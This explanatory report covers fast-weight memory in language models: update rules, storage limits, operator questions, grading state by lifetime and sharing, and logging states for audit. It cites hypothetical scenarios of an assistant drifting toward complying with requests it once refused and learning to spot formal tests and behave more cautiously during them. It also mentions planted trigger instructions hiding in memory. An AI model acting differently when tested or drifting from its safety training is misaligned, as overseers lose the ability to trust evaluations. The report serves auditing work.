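# Auditing knowledge that AI models write into fast weights while running

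## How fast weights store information during use

Fast weights are matrices in some neural networks, including some language models, that change while the network runs and serve as its short-term memory. Users receive such a model as a checkpoint, a file of numbers produced by training. If two machines load the same checkpoint, and one copy reads a year of a company's emails while the other reads a chemistry textbook, the copies can then answer the same question differently because each has rewritten its fast weights. All the checkpoint contains about the fast weights is their initial values and the formula for changing them, so an evaluator can use it to work out how the model will store information, but not what a particular running copy has stored.

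### Slow weights, fast weights and the history of the idea

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit of a network acts on another. Most networks have slow weights, which change during training and then stay fixed. Fast weights multiply signals in the same way, but they keep changing as input arrives. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the combination as two networks, in which a slow net, normally fixed after training, computes the changes to the weights of a fast net.

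Networks with fast and slow weights are much older than today's language models. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection a slow weight that held long-term knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero, so it acted as a temporary overlay. The connection's effective strength was the sum of the two. In their simulation, a small network learned 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings and then five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. Retraining on only 10 of the old pairs improved the other 90 almost as much in the early stages, because the knowledge of each pair was spread over many connections. Later designs also spread knowledge this way, which is a large part of why fast weights are hard to inspect.

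In the 1987 design, the fast and slow weights learned by the same procedure at different rates. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) instead describes one network that learns to produce the weight changes of a second. The appeal was efficient storage, since a single weight could hold a piece of temporary information that would otherwise occupy a whole unit.

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, added a decaying fast-weight matrix to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. In one test, the network read letters paired with digits, such as "c9k8j3f1", and then had to give the digit paired with "c". With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network got 1.81% of the answers wrong, compared with 60.81% for an LSTM, a standard recurrent design. Both got every answer right with 100 units, so the benefit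 of fast weights was that a small network could hold more.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) linked fast weights to current language models. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. The paper showed that linear attention, a more efficient variant, performs the same computation as the fast-weight systems of the early 1990s, apart from a normalising factor. Fast-weight memory has since appeared under many names. Irie and Gershman's table lists ten versions, including DeltaNet and Mamba2, which differ only in the update rule, the formula that computes the next memory from the current memory and the new input.

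### Three update rules

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. In a fast-weight layer the slow weights turn that vector into three others. The key *k* is the address under which to store something, the value *v* is the content to store, and the query *q* is the address to look up. Let *S* be the fast-weight matrix, with d_k rows and d_v columns, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and the value. A read is then one multiplication:

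o = Sᵀq

A write replaces the old matrix S_{t−1} with a new one, S_t. (Many papers use the transpose of this matrix. That mirrors the formulas and changes nothing else.) The oldest of the three rules is the Hebbian sum, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The product k vᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of the key times the *j*-th number of the value. Each write adds one such matrix to the total and removes nothing. A later read returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of the keys returns that key's value exactly, because every other value is multiplied by zero.

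Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, proposed a rule that can also erase:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The final term is the Hebbian write again, scaled by a write strength β between 0 and 1. The bracket, in which *I* is the identity matrix, acts on the old content. For a key of length one, it removes a share β of what the matrix currently returns for that key and does not change what the matrix returns for keys at right angles to it. The gate α, also between 0 and 1, then shrinks all the old content by the same factor. With α close to 0, the layer erases nearly all its old content, which is useful when the subject changes. With α at 1, only the targeted replacement remains, which is the plain delta rule that Schlag and colleagues used in 2021. The slow weights compute α and β for each token, so the model learns during training how to choose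 what to forget.

The third rule treats the memory as a small model in its own right and trains it on the incoming text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, gave this design the name test-time training layer:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(f_W(k_t), v_t)

Here f_W is a small network with weights *W*, and the loss ℓ measures how far its output for the key is from the value. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of change in *W* that raises the loss fastest, so each write moves *W* a step of size η in the opposite direction. This is an ordinary machine learning step, performed while the model is running. A read passes the query through the updated network, giving f_W(q). Sun and colleagues tried both a single matrix and a two-layer network for f_W. Every sequence starts from the same weights W_0, which training can set, and the weights differ between sequences from the first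 write onwards.

*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) derives the first two formulas from the third by taking f_W(k) to be Sᵀk. If the loss is the negative dot product of Sᵀk and v, its gradient is −k vᵀ, and a step of size one gives the Hebbian sum. If the loss is half the squared error, ½‖Sᵀk − v‖², its gradient is k(Sᵀk − v)ᵀ, and a step of size β gives the delta rule. Adding a penalty on large entries in *S* produces a decay like that of α. The Hebbian update therefore doesn't depend on what the matrix already returns for the key, while the delta rule writes only a correction to that output.

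The memory an auditor examines can include more than *W*. The models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also carry accumulators and, in some cases, momentum buffers, which are running records of past changes that influence the next one. The word "state" covers everything the running model carries from one token to the next. Researchers at NVIDIA dispute the common description of test-time training as memorising pairs of keys and values. At least with a two-layer f_W, an auditor should not assume that the weights hold a list of pairs that the right query can retrieve.

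### Two keys and one small matrix

In a small example of what can go wrong, keys have two numbers and values have one, so *S* is a column of two numbers, starting at (0, 0). The first write stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0), and both the Hebbian sum and the delta rule with α = β = 1 produce the state (1, 0). The second write stores the value 0 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one, and they overlap because their dot product is 0.6.

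Under the Hebbian sum, the second write adds zero times the key, so the state stays at (1, 0). A read with the second key then returns 0.6, although the stored value was 0. This error is interference, in which content stored under one key leaks into reads with another.

The delta rule first checks what the state returns for the second key, finds 0.6 where it should find 0, and subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). The new state is (0.64, −0.48). Reading the second key gives 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, which is correct. Reading the first key now gives 0.64 instead of 1. The correction to one entry has partly overwritten the other. Weaker writes and stronger decay trade these errors against each other:

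| Rule for the second write | State afterwards | Read with (1, 0), should be 1 | Read with (0.6, 0.8), should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian sum | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Delta rule, α = 1, β = 1 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Delta rule, α = 1, β = 0.5 | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Gated delta rule, α = 0.5, β = 1 | (0.32, −0.24) | 0.32 | 0 |

The state (1, −0.75) gives the correct answer to both questions. The delta rule would gradually approach it if the two pairs kept alternating, but a single pass through a text doesn't provide that repetition.

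With the delta rule, the order of the writes also affects the final state. If the 0 arrives first, it changes nothing in an empty matrix, and the 1 then produces the state (1, 0), which brings back the 0.6 error. Order doesn't affect the Hebbian sum, but its state after both writes is identical to its state after the first, so nobody could tell from the matrix alone that the second write had happened.

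The way the software groups tokens can also change the result. For speed, Sun and colleagues process tokens in batches of 16 and compute every gradient in a batch from the weights as they stood at the end of the previous one. If both writes of the example fall into one batch, each is computed without the other, and the delta rule ends at (1, 0), the Hebbian answer. If a batch boundary falls between them, it ends at (0.64, −0.48). Larger batches run faster on current chips but reduce accuracy. In models with 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.05 to 12.35 by cutting the batch from 2,048 tokens to 16. Cai and colleagues' language models use larger chunks, of 4,096 tokens. A read inside a chunk uses the memory as it stood at the end of the previous chunk.

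An auditor needs the formula as the code computes it, because rules with the same name can give different results. Irie and Gershman's table lists two gated delta rules. Yang and colleagues' version decays the old content before computing the error, while the other computes the error on the undecayed state. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the second version ends the example at (0.14, −0.48) and returns −0.3 for the second key, whereas Yang and colleagues' version returns 0.

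### How much a state can hold

Stored associations inevitably interfere with each other once a text is long enough. In a space of d_k dimensions, at most d_k keys can be at right angles to each other, and Schlag and colleagues point out that storing more associations than that causes retrieval errors. Key vectors often have about a hundred dimensions, while documents run to many thousands of tokens, so a working fast-weight layer is over this limit most of the time. Which associations survive depends on the update rule.

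Yang and colleagues tested recall in models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding an item in a long text and asking for it afterwards. When the item was a passkey in about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet, which has the delta rule and no gate, retrieved it 98.8% of the time. Mamba2, which has a gate and no delta rule, scored 30.4%, and the gated delta rule scored 91.8%. On a different test, with a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba2 56.2% and the gated delta rule 92.2%. DeltaNet was best on one task and worst on the other, so knowing a model's rule is not enough to tell reliably whether a given fact is still in memory.

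A good memory should overwrite some of what it stores. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, describe an agent that sees a key put in a pantry and later moved to a bedroom. An agent that still answers "pantry" thousands of tokens later is as wrong as one that has lost track of the key. They trained models on such questions, asked after long delays, and then tested them on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters simple facts through filler text. At a nominal length of 8,000 tokens, the training raised a DeltaNet model's accuracy from 4.8% to 9.6%.

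Larger and more flexible memories also forget. In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) work on models that reconstruct moving scenes from images. They compare the instability of fast weights over successive chunks of input to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network tends to lose old skills while it learns new ones. Their method pulls the more important fast weights back towards a running average after each chunk. With the input split into four chunks, this method raised a standard measure of image quality from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels.

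### Attention caches, retrieved documents and fine-tuning

Three other mechanisms let a model use information it did not learn in its initial training, and they are easy to confuse with fast weights.

The attention cache is the closest comparison to fast weights. A standard transformer keeps the key and value of every token in its context window, the stretch of text it can look back over. To read from the cache, it compares the query with every key, sharpens the scores with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average of the values. Schlag and colleagues showed that if the softmax is removed, the stored pairs can be summed into one matrix, Σ k vᵀ, and the outputs do not change. A Hebbian fast-weight layer therefore amounts to attention without the softmax, storing only this sum instead of the individual pairs.

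That total has a fixed size. For keys and values of 128 numbers each, *S* holds 16,384 numbers however much the model has read. A cache with the same dimensions adds 256 numbers per token, so it passes that size after 64 tokens and is 512 times as large after 32,768. Each token has its own entry in the cache, so an engineer can match the entry to a word in the transcript or delete it, whereas *S* adds all the entries together. Deleting a cache entry doesn't remove all of its influence, because the model has already used it to compute later tokens' entries in deeper layers. Many models have both kinds of memory. Yang and colleagues combine gated delta layers with attention over a short sliding window, and Cai and colleagues give their models a window of 4,096 tokens and rely on the fast weights for older material.

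A retrieval system finds a document and pastes its text into the model's input without changing the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an operator can delete a harmful retrieved document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That essay is about models that keep learning in their weights generally, and the contrast is less sharp for fast weights. When a retrieved document passes through a fast-weight layer, its tokens cause writes just as other tokens do. Deleting the document from the library afterwards doesn't remove those writes, which last until they decay, something overwrites them, or the operator resets the memory.

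Fine-tuning is further training of the slow weights. It produces a new checkpoint that is the same for everyone who receives it, and that a developer can number, compare with the old one and test before release. Writes to fast weights differ between conversations and leave no file unless somebody saves one. The mathematics may still be nearly the same. Cai and colleagues mention a design, TTT-E2E, that updates the ordinary feed-forward weights of selected layers during use by training them to predict the next token, which is also the usual training task for a language model. Those weights count as fast weights, rather than fine-tuned ones, as long as the changes stay in the running model and out of the checkpoint.

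### The step that fast weights disturb

Developers of large language models mostly follow a sequence that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative summarises as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The value of the evaluation depends on freezing, which takes no work and is easy to overlook. Because users receive the same model that testers examined, the test report stays valid until the developer releases a new version. The essay argues that this no longer holds when a model learns in deployment, since testers report on a model M but users interact with M′, then M″. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a coding assistant gradually becomes more willing to comply with requests it used to refuse, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have legitimate reasons. The mechanism is fairly plausible.

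Fast weights interfere with the freezing step in a narrower way. Kim and Kothari write the general form of these models as S_t = U_θ(S_{t−1}, x_t), where S_t is the state after the incoming token x_t, θ stands for the slow weights and U is the update rule. Freezing still fixes θ, U and the initial state S_0, but not S_t. An evaluation therefore covers the model only in its initial state and in the states that the test prompts produced. If those prompts were a few hundred tokens long, the tests provide little evidence about a copy that has been reading for a week.

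Any transformer behaves differently depending on what is in its context window, and evaluators have dealt with that for years. A sceptic could therefore argue that fast weights raise no new problem. This objection has considerable force if a model resets its fast weights after every conversation, because each user then starts from the same state as the testers. It is weaker because an inspector can examine a cache's entry for each token, but can see only the total in a fast-weight matrix. It is also weaker because when text drops out of the context window, its cache entries go too, while its effect on the matrix can remain. If the operator also keeps the matrix between conversations, users no longer start from a state the evaluators tested, and the essay's argument applies to fast weights nearly in full.

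## Deciding which state needs an audit

The same checkpoint can run on one service that clears its fast weights after every request and on another that keeps them for months. How much auditing a model needs therefore depends on the operator as well as the developer, so an auditor can't tell from the checkpoint alone. The operator has to explain what changes while the model runs, what triggers a write, when the state resets, who shares it, and whether any of its contents end up in the slow weights.

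### Questions for the operator

The part that changes is easy to locate if the memory has its own layers. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites ordinary feed-forward weights, as TTT-E2E does. It changes the down-projection, the last matrix in each feed-forward block, so an auditor looking for a separate memory module would not find one. The operator must also keep an untouched copy of the matrix to be able to reset it. After some further training, the method improved Qwen3-4B-Base, an existing model with 4 billion parameters, on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

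Small pieces of state, such as counters, also need an audit. *SReWAM* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot's control model a fast-weight memory of what its camera has seen. Each memory module also counts its writes, and the count affects how later reads address the memory, so a copy of the matrices without the counter would behave differently from the original.

Tokens and chunks of text trigger most writes, but the robot memory writes once per camera observation. *MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory from Qualcomm that attaches to an existing transformer and writes only while reading a document. Questions about the document don't change the memory, so a tester can ask as many as needed. A Gated DeltaNet layer, by contrast, writes repeatedly as it processes each test question. *Memoir* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) lets a model write to its memory during repeated internal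 passes over the same input. That version made roughly seven times as many writes per episode as one that wrote only between inputs. Because the number of internal passes can vary, a tester could not tell from a transcript how many writes had occurred.

The user's question can also affect how strongly a document is written into memory. In *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the model scales each chunk's write by its estimated relevance to the query, so two people who upload the same contract and ask about different clauses end up with different states.

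Research papers usually define the reset in terms of a sequence. Cai and colleagues return the fast weights to their learned starting values between sequences, and the robot memory resets at the end of each episode. In a product, the serving software determines what counts as a sequence, which could be one request or everything an agent does in a month. Operators also have a reason to keep state that they could discard. In Cho and colleagues' tests, reading a 128,000-token text took about 149 trillion arithmetic operations, while answering a question from the finished memory took 0.64 trillion. By keeping the memory, operators can use it to answer many questions and add new text later without processing the old text again.

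Most designs keep a separate state for each sequence, so one user's text never reaches another's memory. (The "shared" memory in Cai and colleagues' work is shared between the layers of one model, not between users.) An operator could still have a model read a company handbook once, save the state, and start every employee's session from a copy. The employees would have a common starting point but would not see the effects of each other's writes, as they would if they all wrote to one live memory.

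Consolidation, which moves content from an input stream's private memories into weights that all streams share, is the hardest change to spot afterwards. Jaber and Jaber propose doing this in a "sleep" phase. In their design, each stream has two memories of its own, and all streams share two sets of slow weights, one trainable and one frozen. Consolidation would write to the trainable set. They specify an owner, a lifetime and a write boundary for each part, and an auditor would want much the same information from any operator. They tested a model with 81,738 parameters on an artificial recall task, but did not test consolidation.

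### Which systems are in use

Some released models already use simpler forms of fast-weight memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models combine Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention, and Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 are also available as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The more elaborate test-time training designs are still at the research stage. In the table, "sequence" means whatever the serving software treats as one sequence.

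| System | What changes, and when | When it resets | Who shares it | Consolidated? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Gated DeltaNet layers) | Memory matrices, at every token | At a new sequence, unless the operator restores a saved state | Normally nobody | No | Deployed |
| Mamba-2 | Memory matrices, at every token | As for Qwen3.5 | Normally nobody | No | Deployed, including in hybrids such as IBM's Granite 4.0 |
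| RWKV-7 | Memory matrices, at every token, by a variant of the delta rule | As for Qwen3.5 | Normally nobody | No | Open weights available |
| Large-chunk test-time training (LaCT) | A small network in each layer, after chunks of 2,000 tokens or more | Between sequences | Nobody | No | Research |
| In-place test-time training | Trained down-projection matrices, after chunks that work best at 512 to 1,024 tokens | On return to the trained matrix | Depends on the operator | Only if the operator saves the changed matrix as a new checkpoint | Research |
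| Titans, ATLAS and Nested Learning | A memory network that trains on incoming text; in Nested Learning, several parts at different rates | Depends on the implementation | Depends on the implementation | Nested Learning blurs the line | Research |
| Engram | Additions to the slow weights, in separate training runs | No routine reset | A team or customer | Yes, from the start | Launched; several partnerships still in development |

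Titans, a design from Google researchers, trains a long-term memory network while the model runs, and ATLAS aims to improve that training. Nested Learning treats a whole model as a set of connected learning processes that update at different frequencies. An auditor of such a model would need to check resets separately for each part, because some parts might change every few tokens and others only rarely.

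Engram, a San Francisco company that launched on June 23, 2026, is the closest thing in the table to a commercial model that changes with its customer. Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026), a copy of the launch announcement, describes a continuously improving memory "unique to each customer". Two of the founders, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, describe separate models for each team that learn from the team's documents and from people's interactions with AI agents. Engram needs access to a model's weights to do this, so open-weight models are the easiest to work with. As of late August 2026, AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* listed an agent API as the first product. The work with the software company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey was in development,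 and the Microsoft 365 project was a pilot.

Engram's published experiments are more conventional than the "always training" models it describes on its website. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), the company gave agents a fixed set of notes about a workspace and trained them to use the notes well. Training adjusted LoRA adapters, small matrices that modify the effect of a model's existing weights, and raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points across three workspaces. A model trained once on the first version of its notes still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits. Engram concludes that it doesn't need to retrain after every edit.

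Those adapters are slow weights, so an auditor can treat each version as a new checkpoint. Engram estimates that training costs roughly 5 to 30% as much as building a good set of notes, so frequent new versions are plausible. The notes also change between versions, and an agent that reads them can start to behave differently without any change in its weights.

### Compressed context or a changed model

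Researchers' descriptions of fast weights give some support to the sceptical view that they raise no new problem. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) groups RWKV, DeltaNet and models like Mamba as designs in which earlier tokens write to a compact state that later tokens read. On that description, fast weights are a summary of the context. The checkpoint and the text since the last reset determine the state, so testing the checkpoint on long documents already tests its fast weights.

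Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, back this up with mathematics. The paper covers test-time training on keys and values, including memory networks with several layers, as long as the last layer is a plain matrix *W* with no added constant. Let φ(x) be the output of the earlier layers, written as a row of numbers. One gradient step on a key k_i adds φ_i(k_i)ᵀg_i to *W*, where g_i is the step size times the direction in which the network's output should move to reduce the loss. That is a key multiplied by a value, just as in a Hebbian write. After *t* writes, the result of a read is

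o = φ_t(q) (W_0 + Σ φ_i(k_i)ᵀ g_i)

with the sum running over all the writes so far. This is linear attention over everything the model has read since the reset, plus a contribution from the starting matrix W_0.

Experiments in the same paper count against the idea that the memory is a store of key-value pairs. Liu and colleagues trained a large-chunk language model from scratch with the sign of every memory update reversed, so that each write made the memory worse at matching keys to values. Perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Reading with keys instead of queries gave 16.18. If the layer worked by looking up values, either change should have seriously hurt performance. The analysis does not cover TTT-E2E or similar end-to-end designs.

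In this formula, φ_i and g_i can depend on the state at the time of each write, so changing one early sentence could change many later terms in the sum. Everything that enters the state still comes through the checkpoint's update rule and the inputs.

That point, however, holds for a history of any length, even a year of writes by ten thousand employees to a company's memory. A fine-tuned model is likewise the product of its original checkpoint, its training data and the training procedure, yet nobody would accept a test of the original as a test of the fine-tuned version. Short-lived state is less worrying because testers can, in practice, feed the model histories similar to those its users will create.

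In Feng and colleagues' in-place test-time training, the update adds a sum of products computed from the text to the trained matrix. It can be accurately described as either compressed context or a change to the model's trained weights, so the choice of label does little to settle whether it needs an audit. An auditor learns more by asking when the operator will undo the update.

A January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers a model that has been learning from its users for six months. It describes evaluations as having a half-life, because any interaction may shift the model slightly. It also notes that safety training is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so later learning could overwrite it. In one scenario, a coding assistant learns about software exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. In another,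 it learns to recognise the style of formal tests and behaves more cautiously during them. Constant retesting is an awkward remedy, because a model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models. The scenarios also apply only partly to fast weights. The essay's assistant becomes more willing to comply because its updates reward satisfied users, but the update rules of fast-weight layers have no term for user satisfaction. Most fast-weight designs also don't change the slow weights, so a reset restores the behavior the developer trained. A product that learns from feedback on its agents, as Engram's founders describe, is closer to the essay's scenario.

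The two positions are mostly compatible, because the compressed-context view describes memory that lasts for one request, while the essay is about changes that build up over months. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary long-context tests are enough even for the short-lived memory.

Behaviour can carry over to histories much longer than those in training, at least for simple retrieval. Cho and colleagues trained their memory on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and it still found 96% of single hidden items in texts of 128,000 tokens. The same small language model found 28% when given the whole text in its prompt.

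How well fast weights work seems to depend on the content of the history they store. In-place test-time training did well on RULER, a benchmark that includes many artificial search tasks in long texts. But when Wu and colleagues tried it on LongMemEval-S, which tests memory of long chat histories, accuracy rose only from 33.4% to 33.6%. They suspected that irrelevant passages were drowning out the useful ones. Strengthening the writes from passages that contained answers raised accuracy to 37.8%, while strengthening those from irrelevant passages lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. Performance on one kind of history was therefore a poor guide to performance on another. Wu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether refusals and other safety behaviour vary as much. But a safety test also covers only the histories it contains, and a persistent memory that takes in 20,000 tokens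 a day would outgrow a 128,000-token test within a week.

### Grading state by lifetime and sharing

An auditor can decide how much work a state needs based on how long it lasts and how widely it is shared. Each row below includes the work in the rows above it.

| How the operator treats the state | What can newly go wrong | What the auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Resets it after each request | A long input changes the model's behaviour | Long-context safety tests of the checkpoint, and a check that the reset works |
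| Keeps it for a session | Early material affects later, unrelated tasks | Tests that begin partway through long, varied sessions, and a record of the state |
| Keeps it for a user | Errors or planted instructions last for months, and the history outgrows any test | Regular tests on copies of real states, comparison with the evaluated baseline, and a way to remove content |
| Shares it between users | One person's writes reach another person's answers | Tests for leaks and deliberate corruption, and a record of whose input caused each write |
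| Consolidates it into slow weights | A reset no longer removes the content | A full evaluation of the result as a new checkpoint |

The grade should follow the longest lifetime and widest sharing that the operator's software permits, even if most users never reach them. Sessions vary in length. For the robot memory, a session is one episode with a clear end. An office assistant that runs for six weeks without a reset may also be in a single session, but its state has had as much time to accumulate material as many per-user memories, so it belongs in the third row.

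Even in the first row, the auditor should verify the operator's claim that the state is reset. A simple test is to put an invented fact in one request and ask about it in the next. Comparing the state with its initial values is stricter, because a single question may not reveal a faint trace. The check should include the counters and momentum buffers, since a service could clear the matrices but not these.

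If many users start from copies of one saved state, the auditor can test that state once, like a checkpoint, and then grade each copy by how long it lasts. The fourth row applies only when one person's writes can reach another person. A team's memory usually belongs in that row, even within a single company, because colleagues often have permission to see different things. A personnel file that one manager shows the model could affect its answer to someone who isn't allowed to read the file.

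Like Engram's adapters, consolidated state doesn't change between training runs, which in one respect makes it easier to handle than a live shared memory. Consolidation still goes in the last row because everyone who uses the new weights receives the content, and clearing the fast weights doesn't remove it. Consolidation can also destroy evidence. In Jaber and Jaber's proposed design, the sleep phase resets the fast memory after moving the content into the shared weights. An auditor would then find an empty memory and a slightly different model, and could connect the two only if the operator had saved the memory's state before the reset.

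## Recording the state so that it can be rebuilt

Each write to a fast-weight matrix replaces the previous contents, and the old matrix cannot be worked out from the new one. *HiState* (2026), a design for serving models that mix attention with fast-weight layers, gives the example of a system that has saved its state after token 7 but needs the state after token 5. It cannot use the later copy, so it has to go back to an earlier one and process the tokens again from there. An auditor who learns in June that an assistant misbehaved in April faces the same problem, and cannot recover the state if the operator kept no record in April.

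An operator can keep snapshots, which are complete copies of the state, or a write log, which stores the key, value and gates for each write. An input log takes the least storage because it contains only the tokens. An auditor can rebuild the state from it by running the same checkpoint on those tokens again.

### The cost of each record

A model with 18 fast-weight layers and 16 heads in each layer has 288 heads, where a head is a separate memory with its own keys and values. If each head has a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, the model stores 4.7 million numbers in total. At 32 bits (four bytes) per number, a snapshot takes 18.9 MB. Snapshots of real models come close to this size. *The State Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes hardware for a model with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 11 heads of the same size in each, so its snapshot would take 13 MB at the same precision.

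A write log for the gated delta rule must record 128 numbers for the key, 128 for the value and one for each of the two gates, α and β. At 16 bits each, that comes to 516 bytes per head and 149 kB per token for the whole model, compared with four bytes for a token number.

| Record | Per token | Over 10,000 tokens | How the auditor gets a past state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A snapshot after every token | 18.9 MB | 189 GB | Loads it |
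| Write log | 149 kB | 1.5 GB | Applies the logged writes to the starting state |
| Input log | 4 bytes | 40 kB | Runs the whole model on the tokens |

After only 127 tokens, the write log is as large as a snapshot. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports similar proportions for Qwen3.5-9B, where a snapshot takes 49.1 MiB and a log of the inputs to the fast-weight layers takes 363 KiB per token (a MiB is about 5% more than a MB). *PrefixChain* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that snapshots of larger models, stored as 16-bit numbers, take about 75 MiB for Qwen3.8-27B and 222 MiB for Kimi K3.

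A write log can take two forms. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, use a version of the gated delta rule that is equivalent to

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t u_tᵀ, with u_t = β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)

Here *u* is the correction the write makes, and *v* is the value it was meant to store. In the earlier example with two keys, the second write had the value 0 and the key (0.6, 0.8). A log of values would contain 0 for that write, and a log of corrections would contain −0.6. Corrections are more useful for tracing because the state is a sum of the logged terms, each shrunk by the decay since its write. An auditor who has the starting state and a log that includes both gates can compute either form from the other.

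The decay gate α needs more than 16 bits. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports that random noise of 0.1% on α changed the state by 22%. The gate is usually close to 1, where tiny differences greatly change how long content lasts. A decay of 0.9999 per token keeps content for roughly 10,000 tokens, and 0.999 for roughly 1,000. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a log in that format would round both to 1, which means no forgetting. Logging α at 32 bits adds 576 bytes per token, increasing the log's size by less than half a percent. Noise of 1% on β changed the state by only 0.4%, because later writes correct a badly scaled one.

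### Snapshots that serving software already takes

Serving software, which runs a model for many users at once, already saves fast-weight states for speed. In a technique called prefix caching, when a new request begins with text the model has already processed, such as a long set of instructions, the software loads the saved state instead of processing the text again. By default, the widely used program vLLM saves the state every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B. The gaps are wide because the states are big. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one saved state takes at least as much memory as the attention cache for about 4,000 tokens. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) calls saving the state at every token "prohibitively expensive" and proposes saving it at a few chosen positions and recomputing the rest.

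FrontierReplay comes closest to a working write log. While the model reads a prompt, the system logs the inputs to the fast-weight layers. To rebuild a state, it starts from an earlier snapshot and applies only the writes, skipping the attention and feed-forward layers. In Wang and Wang's tests, replay took 6 to 37 times less computation per token than running the whole model, and the rebuilt states matched those of an uninterrupted run bit for bit. To get an exact match, they also had to log where the original run rounded the state and round at the same points during replay.

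These systems would need changes before an auditor could rely on them. FrontierReplay's log covers at most 1,024 tokens and is deleted as soon as the new snapshot is ready. A 32 GiB cache holds only 105 to 208 snapshots, and new ones replace old ones. An operator would have to copy the records to permanent storage and label each with its time and user.

Compression lets frequent snapshots take up less storage but loses detail. PrefixChain uses a method from video files. It occasionally stores a self-contained state and, in between, stores compressed differences from the previous state. This makes snapshots 31 to 56 times smaller, and in Wang, Yin and colleagues' tests the models kept their accuracy on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. But the system gives more storage to heads whose errors most affect ordinary output, and an instruction planted to work only on a rare trigger might be in a head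 that gets little storage. Compressed snapshots would be good for browsing a long history if the operator also keeps some exact ones.

### An input log with occasional snapshots

For most operators, the best record is a complete input log with exact snapshots at regular intervals. Suppose an office assistant based on the illustrative model keeps one employee's memory for 30 days and reads 20,000 tokens a day. The month's input log takes 2.4 MB and the 30 nightly snapshots take 566 MB, while a write log would take 89 GB.

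Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer on day 21, after 413,000 tokens. The auditor loads the snapshot from the end of day 20 and replays 13,000 tokens. At the speed Wang and Wang measured for Qwen3.5-9B on one A800 graphics chip, that takes about 0.7 seconds. Replaying from the first day would take about 22 seconds, so for one user the snapshots save very little computing. They save much more if 10,000 such employees write to one shared memory, which takes in 200 million tokens a day. At the same speed, a single day takes 3 hours to replay and a month takes almost 4 days.

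Snapshots also let an auditor check the history in pieces. The auditor picks a day at random, replays it from the opening snapshot and compares the result with the closing one. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

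If a model also has attention layers, a replay from tokens needs the attention cache as it stood at the snapshot, because what a fast-weight layer writes depends on what the attention layers below it returned. For Qwen3.8-27B, the cache for about 1,200 tokens is as large as a saved state, so after 20,000 tokens it is about 17 times as large. The operator can avoid storing the cache by taking snapshots between conversations, if each new conversation starts with an empty one. A write log doesn't need the cache, because the logged keys and values already include the effect of attention. Operators of high-risk systems could therefore keep a rolling write log of the last 10,000 tokens, which would take 1.5 GB for each memory.

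### What a complete record contains

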